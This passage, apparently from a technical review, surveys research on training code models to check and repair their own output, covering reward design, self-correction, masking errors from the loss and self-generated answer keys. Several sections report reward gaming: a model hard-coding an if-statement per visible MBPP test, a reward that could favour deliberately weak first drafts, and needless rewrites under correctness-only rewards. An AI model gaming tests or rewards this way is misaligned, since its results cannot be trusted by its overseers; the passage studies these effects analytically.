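The trained verifier alone adds 4.6 points and the trained generator alone adds 6.6. Together they add 11.1, almost exactly the sum. Both roles therefore contribute to the finished system, and neither needs the other to be trained first. However, the first and last scores are the study's main pass@1 results, which involve only one attempt, so it is unclear whether all four rows measure the same procedure.

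The swap can't be used to tell whether learning one skill improved the other, because training covered both. Mohsin and colleagues ran a better test, in which they changed the rewards but kept the same fine-tuned starting model, problems and amount of training. Precision here is the share of accepted patches that were correct.

| Reinforcement learning reward | Problems resolved | Verifier precision |
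|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct patches and good tests | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with extra credit for the assertions that caught errors | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding good tests raised the share of resolved problems by 1.1 percentage points (about three of 270), or by 3.4 points (about nine) with the extra credit for individual assertions. Rewarding only correct patches also improved the verifier a little, raising the share of wrong patches it rejected in a fixed set from 73% to 78%. With the full reward, it rejected 87.4%.

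Each skill may therefore have helped the other slightly, but transfer is not the only explanation. The model can run its test and revise its patch before submitting it, so a better test could lead to a better patch without any improvement in repair skill. A reward for correct patches also indirectly encourages tests that help produce them. The two goals can conflict, however. When Mohsin and colleagues gave correct patches less weight in the reward, precision rose to 43.2%, but the share of problems resolved fell to 38.9%.

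The benchmark *VIBEPASS* (2026) suggests a way to separate these effects. It measures how well a model repairs faulty programs under three conditions: with no test, with a supplied test, and with a test the model writes itself. If training a model to write tests improved its repairs even without a test, that would be much better evidence of transfer.

Mohsin and colleagues also checked whether the verifier could catch only the kinds of errors it had trained on. It rejected 91% of wrong code made with familiar types of changes, but only 74% of the natural mistakes in repairs by other systems. The original model showed a similar drop, from 72% to 51%, so the gap apparently exists because natural errors are harder to catch, not because the verifier failed to generalise. Training helped at least as much with natural errors as with familiar ones.

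Before training, the verifier reportedly rejected 70% of wrong patches, which is hard to explain because the median test contained no assertions and so could fail only by crashing. After training, the median test had 11 assertions. The later figures are therefore easier to interpret, and the size of the verifier's improvement is somewhat uncertain.

### Learning to predict whether code compiles

Predicting whether a program compiles would be the simplest detection task to add to repair or translation training. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed so far adds this task and measures its effect on repair or translation. They use the compiler in other ways. After training their Java-to-Cangjie translator, Liang and colleagues give it the compiler's error messages so that it can revise its drafts. *CodeForge-MA* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compiles and runs candidate training examples,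 discards the ones that fail, and later rewards the model according to the share of tests its code passes. Neither system requires the model to predict whether code will compile.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the contest data from Khan and colleagues already has compile labels. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same repair or translation examples and add the compile labels for only one. A compiler can already check more reliably than a model whether code compiles, so the added training would be worthwhile only if it improved the code the model writes. The benefit would probably be small for Java or Python, whose grammar code models have already learned well, and larger for a language such as Cangjie.

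## Training a model to repair its own output

A model can supply its own faulty code for repair training. The developer needs only programming problems with tests, and one round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes a draft for each problem.
2. Software runs the draft against the tests.
3. If the draft fails, the software records the error message, or the wrong output beside the expected one.
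4. The developer obtains a correct version, which can be a second attempt by the model that passes, a stronger model's answer or a reference solution.
5. The model trains on the revision. The input is the problem, the failed draft and the message, and the target is the correct version.

The updated model then writes new drafts, so the training data continues to reflect the model's current errors. Researchers call such data on-policy.

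### A worked example

*Dr. Boot* (van der Vleuten, 2023) is a master's thesis on teaching one model both to write code and to repair it. The model was a 770-million-parameter CodeT5, and the training problems were 374 short Python exercises from MBPP. The outcome of each draft decided what the model trained on next:

| Outcome | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The draft passes | Problem | The draft |
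| The draft fails and a second attempt passes | Problem, failed draft, feedback | The second attempt |
| Both attempts fail | Problem, failed draft, feedback | The reference solution |

In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the odd numbers in a list, but its draft kept every `i` where `i % 2 == 0`. The feedback showed that the function returned `[2, 4, 6]` instead of `[1, 3, 5]`, and the target changed the 0 to a 1.

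Van der Vleuten ran nine rounds. To limit overfitting, each round started fine-tuning from the original CodeT5 instead of the previous round's model. The final test used whichever of the nine models did best on a validation set. A version without repair used the same loop, but trained the model to produce the reference solution directly whenever a draft failed. The table gives the share of 500 test problems solved, averaged over three runs. Every model received the same prompt.

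| Training | First draft | After one repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions only | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Loop without repair | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Loop with repair, feedback says only that the draft is wrong | 18.5% | 21.4% |
| Loop with repair, feedback includes errors and outputs | 18.4% | 19.9% |

Repair training improved the first drafts as well as the repairs. The loop without repair did slightly better with its own shorter prompt (15.9%), but repair training still led by about 2.5 points, or 12 problems. This is some evidence that learning to repair code also helps a model write it, though the model tested was small and weak. The detailed feedback made no clear difference, so the model may have learned little from the error messages.

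Repairing a draft was also no better than writing a new one. When the models sampled their answers at random, a draft and one repair solved 18.8% of the problems, while two independent drafts from the same model solved 19.9%. Independent drafts are faster too, because the model can generate them in parallel.

On APPS, a set of much harder contest problems, repair training lowered the pass rate of sampled drafts from 0.28% to 0.19%. Many of these problems are longer than the 512 tokens that CodeT5 was built to read. To make a repair prompt fit, the software cut text from the beginning, so the model often trained on a failed program without the full problem statement.

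When the prompt showed all three tests for an MBPP problem, the model learned to write an `if` statement for each one, and these useless programs entered the training data as correct. Van der Vleuten then showed the model only one test and hid the other two. Some of the example tests in APPS were wrong, which can train a model to repeat their errors.

### Fix rate and break rate

In *Dr. Boot*, the model revised only drafts that had failed a test, so it could not break a draft that passed every test. Without test results to guide its revisions, a model may turn a correct draft into a wrong one. The fix rate is the share of wrong drafts that revision corrects, and the break rate is the share of correct drafts that it makes wrong.

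Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are right. With a fix rate of 20%, revision corrects 8 of the 40 wrong drafts. With a break rate of 5%, it spoils 3 of the 60 correct ones, which leaves 65 right. With a break rate of 15%, it spoils 9, and the total falls to 59. In general, if a share a of the drafts is right, the share after revision is

a + (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate

Fix and break rates that improve a weak model's output can make a strong model's output worse. If 90 of the 100 drafts are right, a fix rate of 20% corrects only 2, while a break rate of 5% spoils 4 or 5. As a model's drafts improve, it has to break a smaller share of the correct ones.

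### Why borrowed errors teach little

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied revision without tests in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their models, Gemini 1.0 Pro for code and Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics, received their own first answer with an instruction to correct any error, but no indication of whether there was one.

They compared several methods, including supervised training on pairs of answers to the same problem, one wrong and one correct. For code, they trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval's 164 problems. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

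| Method | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 88 | 13 of 76 (17%) | 8 of 88 (9%) | 93 |
| No training, prompted to criticise and refine | 88 | 16 of 76 (21%) | 18 of 88 (20%) | 86 |
| Supervised pairs | 92 | 7 of 72 (10%) | 10 of 92 (11%) | 89 |
| SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method | 86 | 25 of 78 (32%) | 5 of 86 (6%) | 106 |

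Supervised training made the model worse at revising its own drafts, but on a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, it raised the share repaired from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to the 60.6% reached with SCoRe. A high repair rate on another model's programs is therefore poor evidence that a model can correct its own.

Kumar and colleagues identified two causes, one of which is a mismatch between the errors in the training data and the errors the model makes after training. In the mathematics experiments, the model got steadily better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own current ones.

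The other problem is that revisions barely change the draft. Adding pairs in which both answers are correct to the supervised mathematics data made the model stop correcting altogether, though such pairs seem a sensible way to keep it from breaking good drafts. The model scored 55.0% before and after revision, and revision neither fixed nor broke any answers.

Fresh data removes the mismatch, but the model still tends to leave its drafts unchanged. Rewarding the model for a correct second answer to its own current draft improved both answers but did not widen the gap between them. A model can earn that reward by learning to revise, or by writing the best first answer it can and then repeating it. Both strategies can score equally well on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat its first answer.

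The mismatch is hard to remove by making artificial errors more realistic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using four-digit multiplication, small Sudoku puzzles and three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They inserted a wrong step into some of the worked solutions, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the wrong step from the loss, so the model did not learn to produce it.

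They designed the errors after studying what fine-tuned models got wrong. In multiplication, more than 95% of the models' real errors turned up, digit for digit, among 10,000 samples of artificial ones. Even so, the training worked mainly on artificial errors:

| Model and task | Measure | Artificial errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | Noticed | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Noticed | 83% | 20% |
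| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | Noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The models often flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model still assigned the wrong step the highest probability.

That would explain why matching the errors is not enough. Suppose a model has learned that Java statements end in a semicolon, but not that Java's `%` differs from Python's. If someone deletes a semicolon from its code, the omission stands out because the model would have written one there. The faulty `%` in `hourOfDay` does not stand out, because the model would write the same thing. Artificial errors mostly affect code the model can already write correctly, unlike the errors it makes itself. The experiment did not involve code, but there is no obvious reason why code would be different.

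A model's own errors are not always the best training material, however. In the *HELO-APR* experiments on Ruby and Rust, which used a fixed set of test bugs, training on translated bugs worked better than training on the model's own faulty programs. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), one model both inserts bugs into correct programs and repairs them. If unit tests provide the only reward, the inserted bugs gradually become less realistic, so the method ties them to reference examples. Without those examples, repair improves on the model's own bugs but gets worse on bugs that people wrote, according to a summary in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* by Batjargal and Tomuro (2026).

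### Rewarding the improvement

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards the model only for a correct second answer and uses a strong penalty to keep its first answers close to the original model's. This prevents the model from improving only its first answer and trains it to change a draft.

In the second stage, the first answer (the draft) and the second answer both earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁). The rewards r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the second answer earns 3 for fixing a wrong draft, 1 for keeping a correct one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong and −2 for breaking a correct one. Without the bonus, fixing a wrong draft would earn the same as repeating a correct one.

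On HumanEval, the whole gain came from revision, since the trained model's first drafts were slightly worse than the original model's (86 correct instead of 88). In mathematics, the accuracy of first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and revision added another 4.4 points. Revision added only 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus, so both seem to matter.

Revision also helped more than extra attempts, unlike in *Dr. Boot*. With 32 answers per mathematics problem and a majority vote, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the answers were independent and by 10.5 points when half were revisions.

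### When the model is too small to revise

SCoRe assumes that the model sometimes changes its answer, but small models may hardly ever do so. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applied SCoRe's first stage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the reward fell to zero.

When Qwen's second answer was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The penalty that keeps the first answer from changing therefore also kept the second from changing, while the reward pushed the second to change. Two further runs support this explanation. Training did not collapse in a run without the penalty, or in a run that kept the penalty but first fine-tuned Qwen to give two different answers.

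Their remedy, CoCoS, drops the special penalty and uses one reward for the pair of answers:

R = (r₂ − r₁) + 0.5 × r₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests passed, so a revision that passes two tests instead of one earns partial credit. Rewarding only the difference r₂ − r₁ would encourage the model to write bad drafts, and the extra term is meant to prevent that.

It only weakens the incentive, though, because the formula simplifies to r₂ − 0.5 × r₁. A wrong draft that becomes correct still earns more than a correct draft that stays correct (1 versus 0.5). The model did not exploit this, perhaps because the same weights produce both answers and anything that improves the second tends to improve the first.

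On the 500 MBPP test problems, the trained Qwen model solved 45.0% with its first drafts and 54.2% after revision. It fixed 55 of 275 wrong drafts (20%) and broke 9 of 225 correct ones (4%). A separate correction model fixed about as many wrong drafts but broke more than three times as many correct ones. The untrained Qwen, given three examples in its prompt, went from 43.8% to 44.6%. Its first drafts were almost as accurate as the trained model's, so nearly all of the benefit of training came from better revision.

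On HumanEval, which was not in the training data, revision added 2.4 to 5.5 points (four to nine problems) for the three small models that Cho and colleagues tested. Some corrections were shallow. In one of their examples, the draft was right except for the function's name, and the revision changed only that.

### Needless edits

Reinforcement learning can also push a model towards changing too much. If the reward depends only on test results, rewriting a whole program is rewarded as much as correcting one line. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with Qwen2.5-Coder models trained to repair Python and Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The model made its own training data by inserting bugs into correct programs, so it was trained to repair bugs it had added deliberately rather than errors in its own failed drafts.

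Edit cost is the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the faulty program. Edit cost rose above 0.6 as training for correctness went on. The table shows the 7B model's results. A repair counts as precise if it passes the tests and its edit cost is no higher than the reference fix's.

| Training | Python, passes | Python, precise | Verilog, passes | Verilog, precise |
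|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| None, prompt asks for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Reward for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

In one Python example, the faulty function rounded halves in the wrong direction because its `floor` and `ceil` calls were swapped. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the whole function, which fixed positive halves but still rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15. The model trained for small edits swapped the two calls back.

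The penalty that produced this difference takes at most 0.05 off the reward of 1 for a correct repair. It applies only to large edits, and only when at least 80% of the model's attempts at the bug succeed. Such a small penalty probably works because this kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same bug with one another. When all the attempts are correct, only the size of the edit makes their rewards differ.

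Needless rewriting also seems to harm transfer between languages. The 7B model's pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8% after training on Python for correctness alone, but stayed about the same in the version trained for small edits.

The Verilog scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Ke and colleagues had models insert the test bugs into programs from the same collection that supplied the training programs. Precision still rose by 21 points on the Python test, where people inserted the bugs by hand. The 3B model's repairs became less varied after training for small edits. With ten attempts per Python bug, it solved 81.1%, compared with 86.5% before any training.

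A model that checks its own translations should avoid needless edits, because each one could break a correct draft, and a rewritten function is harder to compare with the original program.

### One adapter for writing, comparing and repairing

Batjargal and Tomuro tested whether a single adapter could learn to write code, compare programs and repair its own failures at the same time. Their setup is close to joint training on translation, detection and repair, but code writing replaces translation and program comparison replaces detection.

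They adapted a method from *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning normally grades a model's answers, updates the model and discards the answers. SPARK reuses them to train the same model to judge whether an answer is correct, choose the better of two, and revise a wrong one. On seven tests of mathematical and visual reasoning, it raised a 7B model's average score from 49.1 to 58.8. Most of that gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 55.2 without reusing the answers.

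For code, Batjargal and Tomuro trained a QLoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with 311 MBPP problems. Each iteration of the joint run had two phases:

1. The model wrote four to eight programs per problem. Programs that passed more tests than the others for the same problem became more likely, and the rest became less likely.
2. The same adapter trained on examples made from those programs. In a comparison, the model saw a passing and a failing program and answered with one letter. In a repair, it saw its failed program and the error message, and the target was one of its own passing programs or, if there was none, the reference solution.

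They left out simple correct-or-incorrect judgements because they expected one-word targets to interfere with writing whole programs. They weighted repair examples twenty times as heavily as comparisons and multiplied the loss for the whole second phase by 0.02. A control run, "execution only", used just the first phase.

They also used KL divergence to measure how far each trained model had drifted from the original. KL divergence is the average of log(p_new / p_original) over text that the trained model generates, and it is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities.

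| | HumanEval | Held-out MBPP | Training problems | Drift | Failed programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6% | 63.4% | – | 0 | 4 of 34 |
| Execution only, iteration 5 | 79.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 0.0024 | – |
| Joint, iteration 5 | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% | 0.0822 | 3 of 37 |
| Joint, iteration 6 | 77.4% | 63.2% | 69.6% | 0.0957 | 3 of 36 |

At iteration 5, the joint model had drifted about 34 times as far as the execution-only model and scored 2.6 points lower on HumanEval (0.771 against 0.796). Although it was trained on repair, its repair rate was below the starting value at every iteration.

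The evidence of harm is weak. Batjargal and Tomuro ran each version once, and the tests had only 164 and 100 problems. The HumanEval gap is about four problems, and the drop in repairs is a single program. The drift is too large to dismiss in the same way, but drift alone doesn't show harm, because successful training also changes a model. The safest reading is that the second phase changed the model a lot without visible benefit.

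They say that joint training improved performance on the training problems but that the gains did not carry over to new ones. However, at iteration 5 the joint model was behind the execution-only model on the training problems too. It exceeded the execution-only model's iteration 5 score only at iteration 6, which the execution-only run never completed because of a server interruption.

Batjargal and Tomuro offer four explanations for the poor result:

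- The targets differ too much in form, from one letter to a whole program.
- Short targets pulled the model towards short output. The average program fell from 185 tokens to 95 by iteration 5, while the execution-only model stayed near 180.
- All the tasks changed the same adapter, so they interfered with one another.
- The repair targets were often reference solutions instead of genuine corrections of the draft.

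The last of these seems the most convincing. A reference solution may have nothing in common with the failed draft, so the example trains the model to replace its code rather than repair it. The second phase was also supervised training, which had already failed to teach Gemini to correct itself.

The reference solutions could also explain the shorter programs. MBPP's solutions average only 6.8 lines, according to van der Vleuten, and the model may have picked up their terse style. The one-letter answers are a less likely cause because they had little weight.

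The experiment cannot show that sharing an adapter was the problem, because there was no run with separate adapters. The joint model also received more updates than the execution-only model, which could have caused some of the drift. The strength of the second phase affected both drift and the HumanEval score. In shorter trial runs of three iterations, a weight of 0.10 gave a drift of 0.0941 and a HumanEval score of 77.3%, while a weight of 0.03 with a stronger penalty on drift gave 0.0136 and 80.0%.

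*Dr. Boot* also fell back on reference solutions, yet its first drafts improved. Its starting model was much weaker, however. CodeT5 solved about 15% of its MBPP test problems after ordinary fine-tuning, so it could learn from almost any correct program. Qwen2.5-Coder already solved 63% of its held-out MBPP problems and 80% of HumanEval, so it had much less to learn from simple reference solutions.

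## How a model can learn to trust its own errors

Training a model on its own drafts can make its errors more persistent in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The training loss may include the faulty draft, so the model learns to write it. The model may learn to copy the draft when it should correct it. Or the developer may use the model's own judgement, or programs it wrote, to decide which answers count as correct.

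### When the loss includes the faulty draft

A repair example normally has the failed draft in its input, and the loss covers only the target, so training does not make the draft more likely. If a developer instead trains a model to write a draft, check it and revise it in a single response, the whole response is the target, so training makes the failed draft more likely too. For `hourOfDay`, the response would contain the Java function with `%`, a remark that the remainder is wrong for early dates, and the corrected function with `floorMod`.

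If the loss covers all of this text, training raises the probability of both the faulty `%` and the correction. The model becomes more likely to make the error in its first draft, and the user gets correct code only if the model then fixes it.

The usual precaution is to leave the draft's tokens out of the loss:

loss = −the sum, over every position t, of m_t × log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here m_t is 0 for tokens in the faulty draft and 1 for all others. The model still reads the draft as context for the correction but does not learn to produce it. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a method that computes the loss only on the text after the error. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, leave wrong first answers to maths problems out of the loss but keep correct ones in.

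Supervised training on corrections can still work poorly when it leaves out the draft. After the supervised stage, the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 39.2 for Han and colleagues' 7B Qwen2.5 model and from 34.1 to 26.5 for their 3B model, but rose by 4.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. It took reinforcement learning to bring all three models above their starting scores. Wu and colleagues also left out the draft when they trained on artificial errors, and that training worked poorly too.

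Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether the exclusion matters. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated maths word problems, in which each solution step calculates one quantity. They added errors to the solutions by inserting a quantity that could not yet be calculated, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step.

In pretraining, excluding the errors from the loss made almost no difference. Models trained on error-free solutions averaged 91.8% accuracy. With a 50% chance of an error at each step and the same number of training tokens, the average rose to 97.5% when the errors were in the loss and 97.7% when they were not. The models also made few of the errors they had seen. After training with a 20% error rate, they went back to correct a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

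One reason is that the inserted errors varied so much. Suppose a solution has two correct next steps and eight wrong ones. Even if half the training examples contain an error at this point, each correct step has a probability of 25% and each wrong step only about 6%, so a model that chooses the most probable step will still choose a correct one.

A model's own coding errors are probably less varied. If it translates Python's `%` as Java's `%` in most of its drafts, the wrong token is already the most probable one, and training on those drafts will keep it that way. The pretraining result therefore doesn't justify leaving a model's own errors in the loss.

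The exclusion did matter when Ye and colleagues used a small adapter to fine-tune the model trained on error-free solutions. That model scored 91.8% before fine-tuning, and the table shows its average accuracy after fine-tuning on solutions with a 20% error rate.

| What the fine-tuning trained | Errors in the loss | Errors left out |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 4 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 87.1% | 91.6% |
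| Adapter of rank 32 | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Adapter of rank 128 | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| All the weights | 96.9% | 96.9% |

The small adapters made the model clearly worse when the loss included the errors. Leaving the errors out recovered most of the lost performance. Haque and colleagues used adapters of rank 8 for their joint code models, so a developer who trains a similar adapter on drafts and corrections should probably leave the drafts out of the loss. This is an extrapolation from synthetic maths, but the precaution takes almost no effort.

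The best adapter gained only about one point, while training all the weights gained five. Ye and colleagues conclude that an adapter cannot teach error correction to a model that has seen only error-free solutions. Code models have seen many corrections in pretraining, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

### Copying the draft

A model can learn to reproduce a faulty draft even when the loss excludes it, because the draft is still in the input. Small repair models reproduced other people's bugs this way, and Gemini reproduced its own first answers.

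In *CYCLE*, Ding, Min and colleagues (2024) gave each model its own failed Python solutions to HumanEval problems, together with the test results. CodeGen 2.7B returned an exact copy of the failed program in 42.2% of cases, and StarCoder 3B did so in 64.8%.

They then trained four models of 350 million to 3 billion parameters to correct their own drafts, using 7,108 contest problems. The input was the problem, the failed draft and the test results, and the target was a reference solution. To discourage copying, they hid a random 5% of the draft's tokens from the model during training.

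For a draft of 35 tokens, about the length of `hourOfDay`, this would leave at least one gap in 83% of the training examples, so a model that only copied the draft would often reach a missing token. But a gap would cover the faulty `%` in only one example out of 20. The method therefore makes copying less reliable without showing the model where the error is.

The table shows the effect on the 350M model, which could revise each program up to four times.

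| Benchmark | Exact copies, nothing hidden | Exact copies, 5% hidden | Solved, nothing hidden | Solved, 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8.2% | 7.1% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| MBPP, cleaned version | 15.7% | 12.9% | 31.4% | 32.6% |
| APPS, filtered version | 1.2% | 1.2% | 7.8% | 8.7% |

Hiding tokens helped slightly on all three benchmarks. The model solved one more problem on HumanEval, five more on MBPP and 11 more on APPS. Hiding 15% or 30% of the tokens worked less well, probably because too little of the draft remained visible for the model to reuse its good parts.

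The rest of the training seems to have mattered more. Revision raised the trained 350M model's HumanEval score from 14.0% to 20.7%, while a copy trained only on correct solutions improved from 12.2% to 14.0%. When Ding, Min and colleagues withheld the test results, the trained model reached only 15.9% after revision, so it was using them. However, the same tests provided both the feedback and the final score, as in several of the repair systems described earlier.

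### Errors a model corrects only in other people's text

A model sometimes leaves an error in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) studied this by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and letting the model continue. In one example, the model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement was in its own reply, it ended the reply there.

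Tsui calls the difference the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. Across 14 open models and three sets of maths problems, the average was 64.5%. A smaller test on logic and object-tracking puzzles gave 62.8%. None of the tests used code.

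The headline figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted into the models' replies, not errors the models had made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and failed to correct. When Tsui moved these into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot therefore explains only a small part of why models miss their own errors. In most cases, the model could not correct the error in either place, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge needed to avoid it.

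Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,306 worked solutions by reasoning models, which often stop to reconsider a step. This reduced the blind spot by 76.0% on the maths problems, even though fewer than 2% of the training examples were about maths. The model had apparently learned a general habit of rechecking rather than any new maths.

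Tsui's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data contains very few corrections. In five widely used datasets, the median example has no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples have 30 and 170 such words.

LoRA's success here seems to contradict the conclusion of Ye and colleagues. The results probably differ because Llama's pretraining text already contained corrections, so the adapter only had to make the model use an ability it already had. The models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned had been pretrained on text without any corrections.

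Every item in Tsui's main tests contains an error, so the results do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. If a model writes mostly correct code, abandoning even a small share of its correct answers could cancel the benefit.

### Filtering drafts with the model's own verdicts

A developer who has no tests might ask the model to judge its own drafts, then train it on the ones it accepts. How well this works depends on three quantities:

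- e, the share of drafts that are wrong
- a, the share of wrong drafts that the judge accepts
- c, the share of correct drafts that the judge accepts

The accepted drafts consist of wrong ones, which make up ea of all the drafts, and correct ones, which make up (1 − e)c. The share of the accepted drafts that are wrong is therefore

ea / (ea + (1 − e)c)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 drafts are wrong (e = 0.4) and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones (c = 0.95). The table shows what happens as the judge accepts more of the wrong drafts.

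| Share of wrong drafts accepted (a) | Wrong drafts kept | Correct drafts kept | Share of kept drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 570 | 6.6% |
| 0.60 | 240 | 570 | 29.6% |
| 0.95 | 380 | 570 | 40.0% |

In the last row, the judge accepts wrong and correct drafts equally often, so filtering does not increase the share of correct drafts. The second row could describe a judge that shares many of the writer's errors. All three judges treat correct code the same way, so a developer who checks them only on correct code could not tell them apart.

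A judge can also be accurate on average and still miss many of the writer's own errors. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier to read their maths model's internal state and predict whether the model could work out a given quantity yet. The classifier was about 99% accurate over all the quantities in a problem, but it recognised only about 60% of the cases where the model had just chosen a quantity too early. For these errors, a was therefore about 0.4.

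Filtering can even make a shared error more common. Suppose that 200 of the 400 wrong drafts contain the faulty `%` and the other 200 contain other errors. The judge rejects all of the second group but accepts every draft with the faulty `%` because, like the writer, it treats `%` as having the same meaning in Java as in Python. It keeps 200 wrong drafts and 570 correct ones. The share of wrong drafts falls from 40% to 26%, but the share with the `%` error rises from 20% to 26%. Training on this set would reduce the model's other errors but reinforce the `%` error.

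### Using model output as the input instead

Back-translation also trains a model on its own output, but uses that output as the input rather than the target. To train a Python-to-Java translator without matched programs, a developer has a model translate human-written Java code into Python. The developer then trains the translator on the reversed pairs, with the model's Python as the input and the original Java as the target.

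The translator still learns to write good Java if the Python is clumsy or does not run. The breaker in Break-It-Fix-It relies on the same principle, since the model makes the faulty input and a person wrote the target. In self-training with a filter, by contrast, any error the filter misses becomes part of a target.

A clean target can still be wrong for its input. Suppose the original Java uses `%` and its author relied on how Java treats negative numbers. A model that treats `%` as the same in both languages will write `%` in the Python too, which changes what the program does. The reversed pair then trains the translator to turn Python's `%` into Java's `%`. This is the error in `hourOfDay`, even though a person wrote every token of the target. Back-translation protects the translator from learning to write broken Java, but not from learning incorrect correspondences between the two languages.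 The developer would have to run both programs on a negative number to find the mismatch.

### An answer key with the model's own misreading

Running code seems to be a more objective check than asking a model to judge it, but not if the model wrote the code used as the standard. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this by giving a model a misconception and then trying to train it away.

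They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "less than n". Asked how many of the prices 3, 5 and 7 are at most 5, the model would answer one instead of two. The task was to predict the output of code, not to translate or repair it. Each round of training went like this:

1. The model wrote one-sentence specifications, each with a program that carried it out and an example call.
2. Software produced an answer key for each call.
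3. The same model saw only the specification and the call, and made eight attempts to predict the output.
4. The software kept tasks on which between one and seven attempts matched the key. It dropped the tasks on which none or all of them matched.
5. The model trained on up to two of the matching solutions for each task.

In some runs, the key came from running the model's own program. In others, it came from a program that the original model, which did not have the misreading, had written for the same specification. A control run used the model's own programs but left out tasks about limits. The table shows the share of correct answers after three rounds, on questions where the misreading leads to a wrong answer.

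| Run | Before the loop | Key from the model's own program | Control | Key from the unaffected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong misreading, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong misreading, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weaker misreading, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weaker misreading, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

When the model's own programs supplied the answer key, the share of correct answers never rose above 0.03. The programs contained the same misreading, so running them gave the wrong answer on all 1,302 tasks that Chauhan and colleagues audited. On these tasks, the filter accepted misread answers and rejected correct ones, which means that in the formula a was close to 1 and c was close to 0.

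The key from the unaffected model helped in all four runs, and the share of correct answers reached 0.88 in the one that continued for six rounds. This is close to a best case, because Chauhan and colleagues knew that the original model did not have the misreading they had planted. A developer who uses another model to write the key will not usually know which errors the two models share.

The experiment is better evidence that a model's own key preserves an error than that it strengthens one. When the misreading was strong, training with that key lowered the share of misread answers from about 0.92 to 0.81 but did not produce more correct ones. When the misreading was weaker, its share rose from 0.75 to 0.83 in one run and 0.88 in the other. Chauhan and colleagues think the model was mainly making fewer counting mistakes while still misreading "at most".

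They also studied two errors the original model already made about Python. It rounded halves away from zero in 61% of its answers on the relevant test questions, while Python rounds them to the nearest even number. In 41%, it treated `//` and `%` as if they rounded towards zero, as integer division does in Java.

For these errors, running the model's own programs gave the right answer key, because Python determines what `%` does. After three rounds, the rounding error appeared in 4% of answers, and the `%` error in 10% in one run and 6% in the other. In the control runs, which never trained on tasks where these errors mattered, the rounding error appeared in 37% to 56% of answers and the `%` error in 33% to 39%. Running a program can therefore correct a model's error about what code does, but not an error about what the code is supposed to do if the model has already written that error into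 the program.

### Why a correct key may not be enough

A correct key helps only if the training data includes tasks that expose the error. Chauhan and colleagues describe three conditions, which they call gates:

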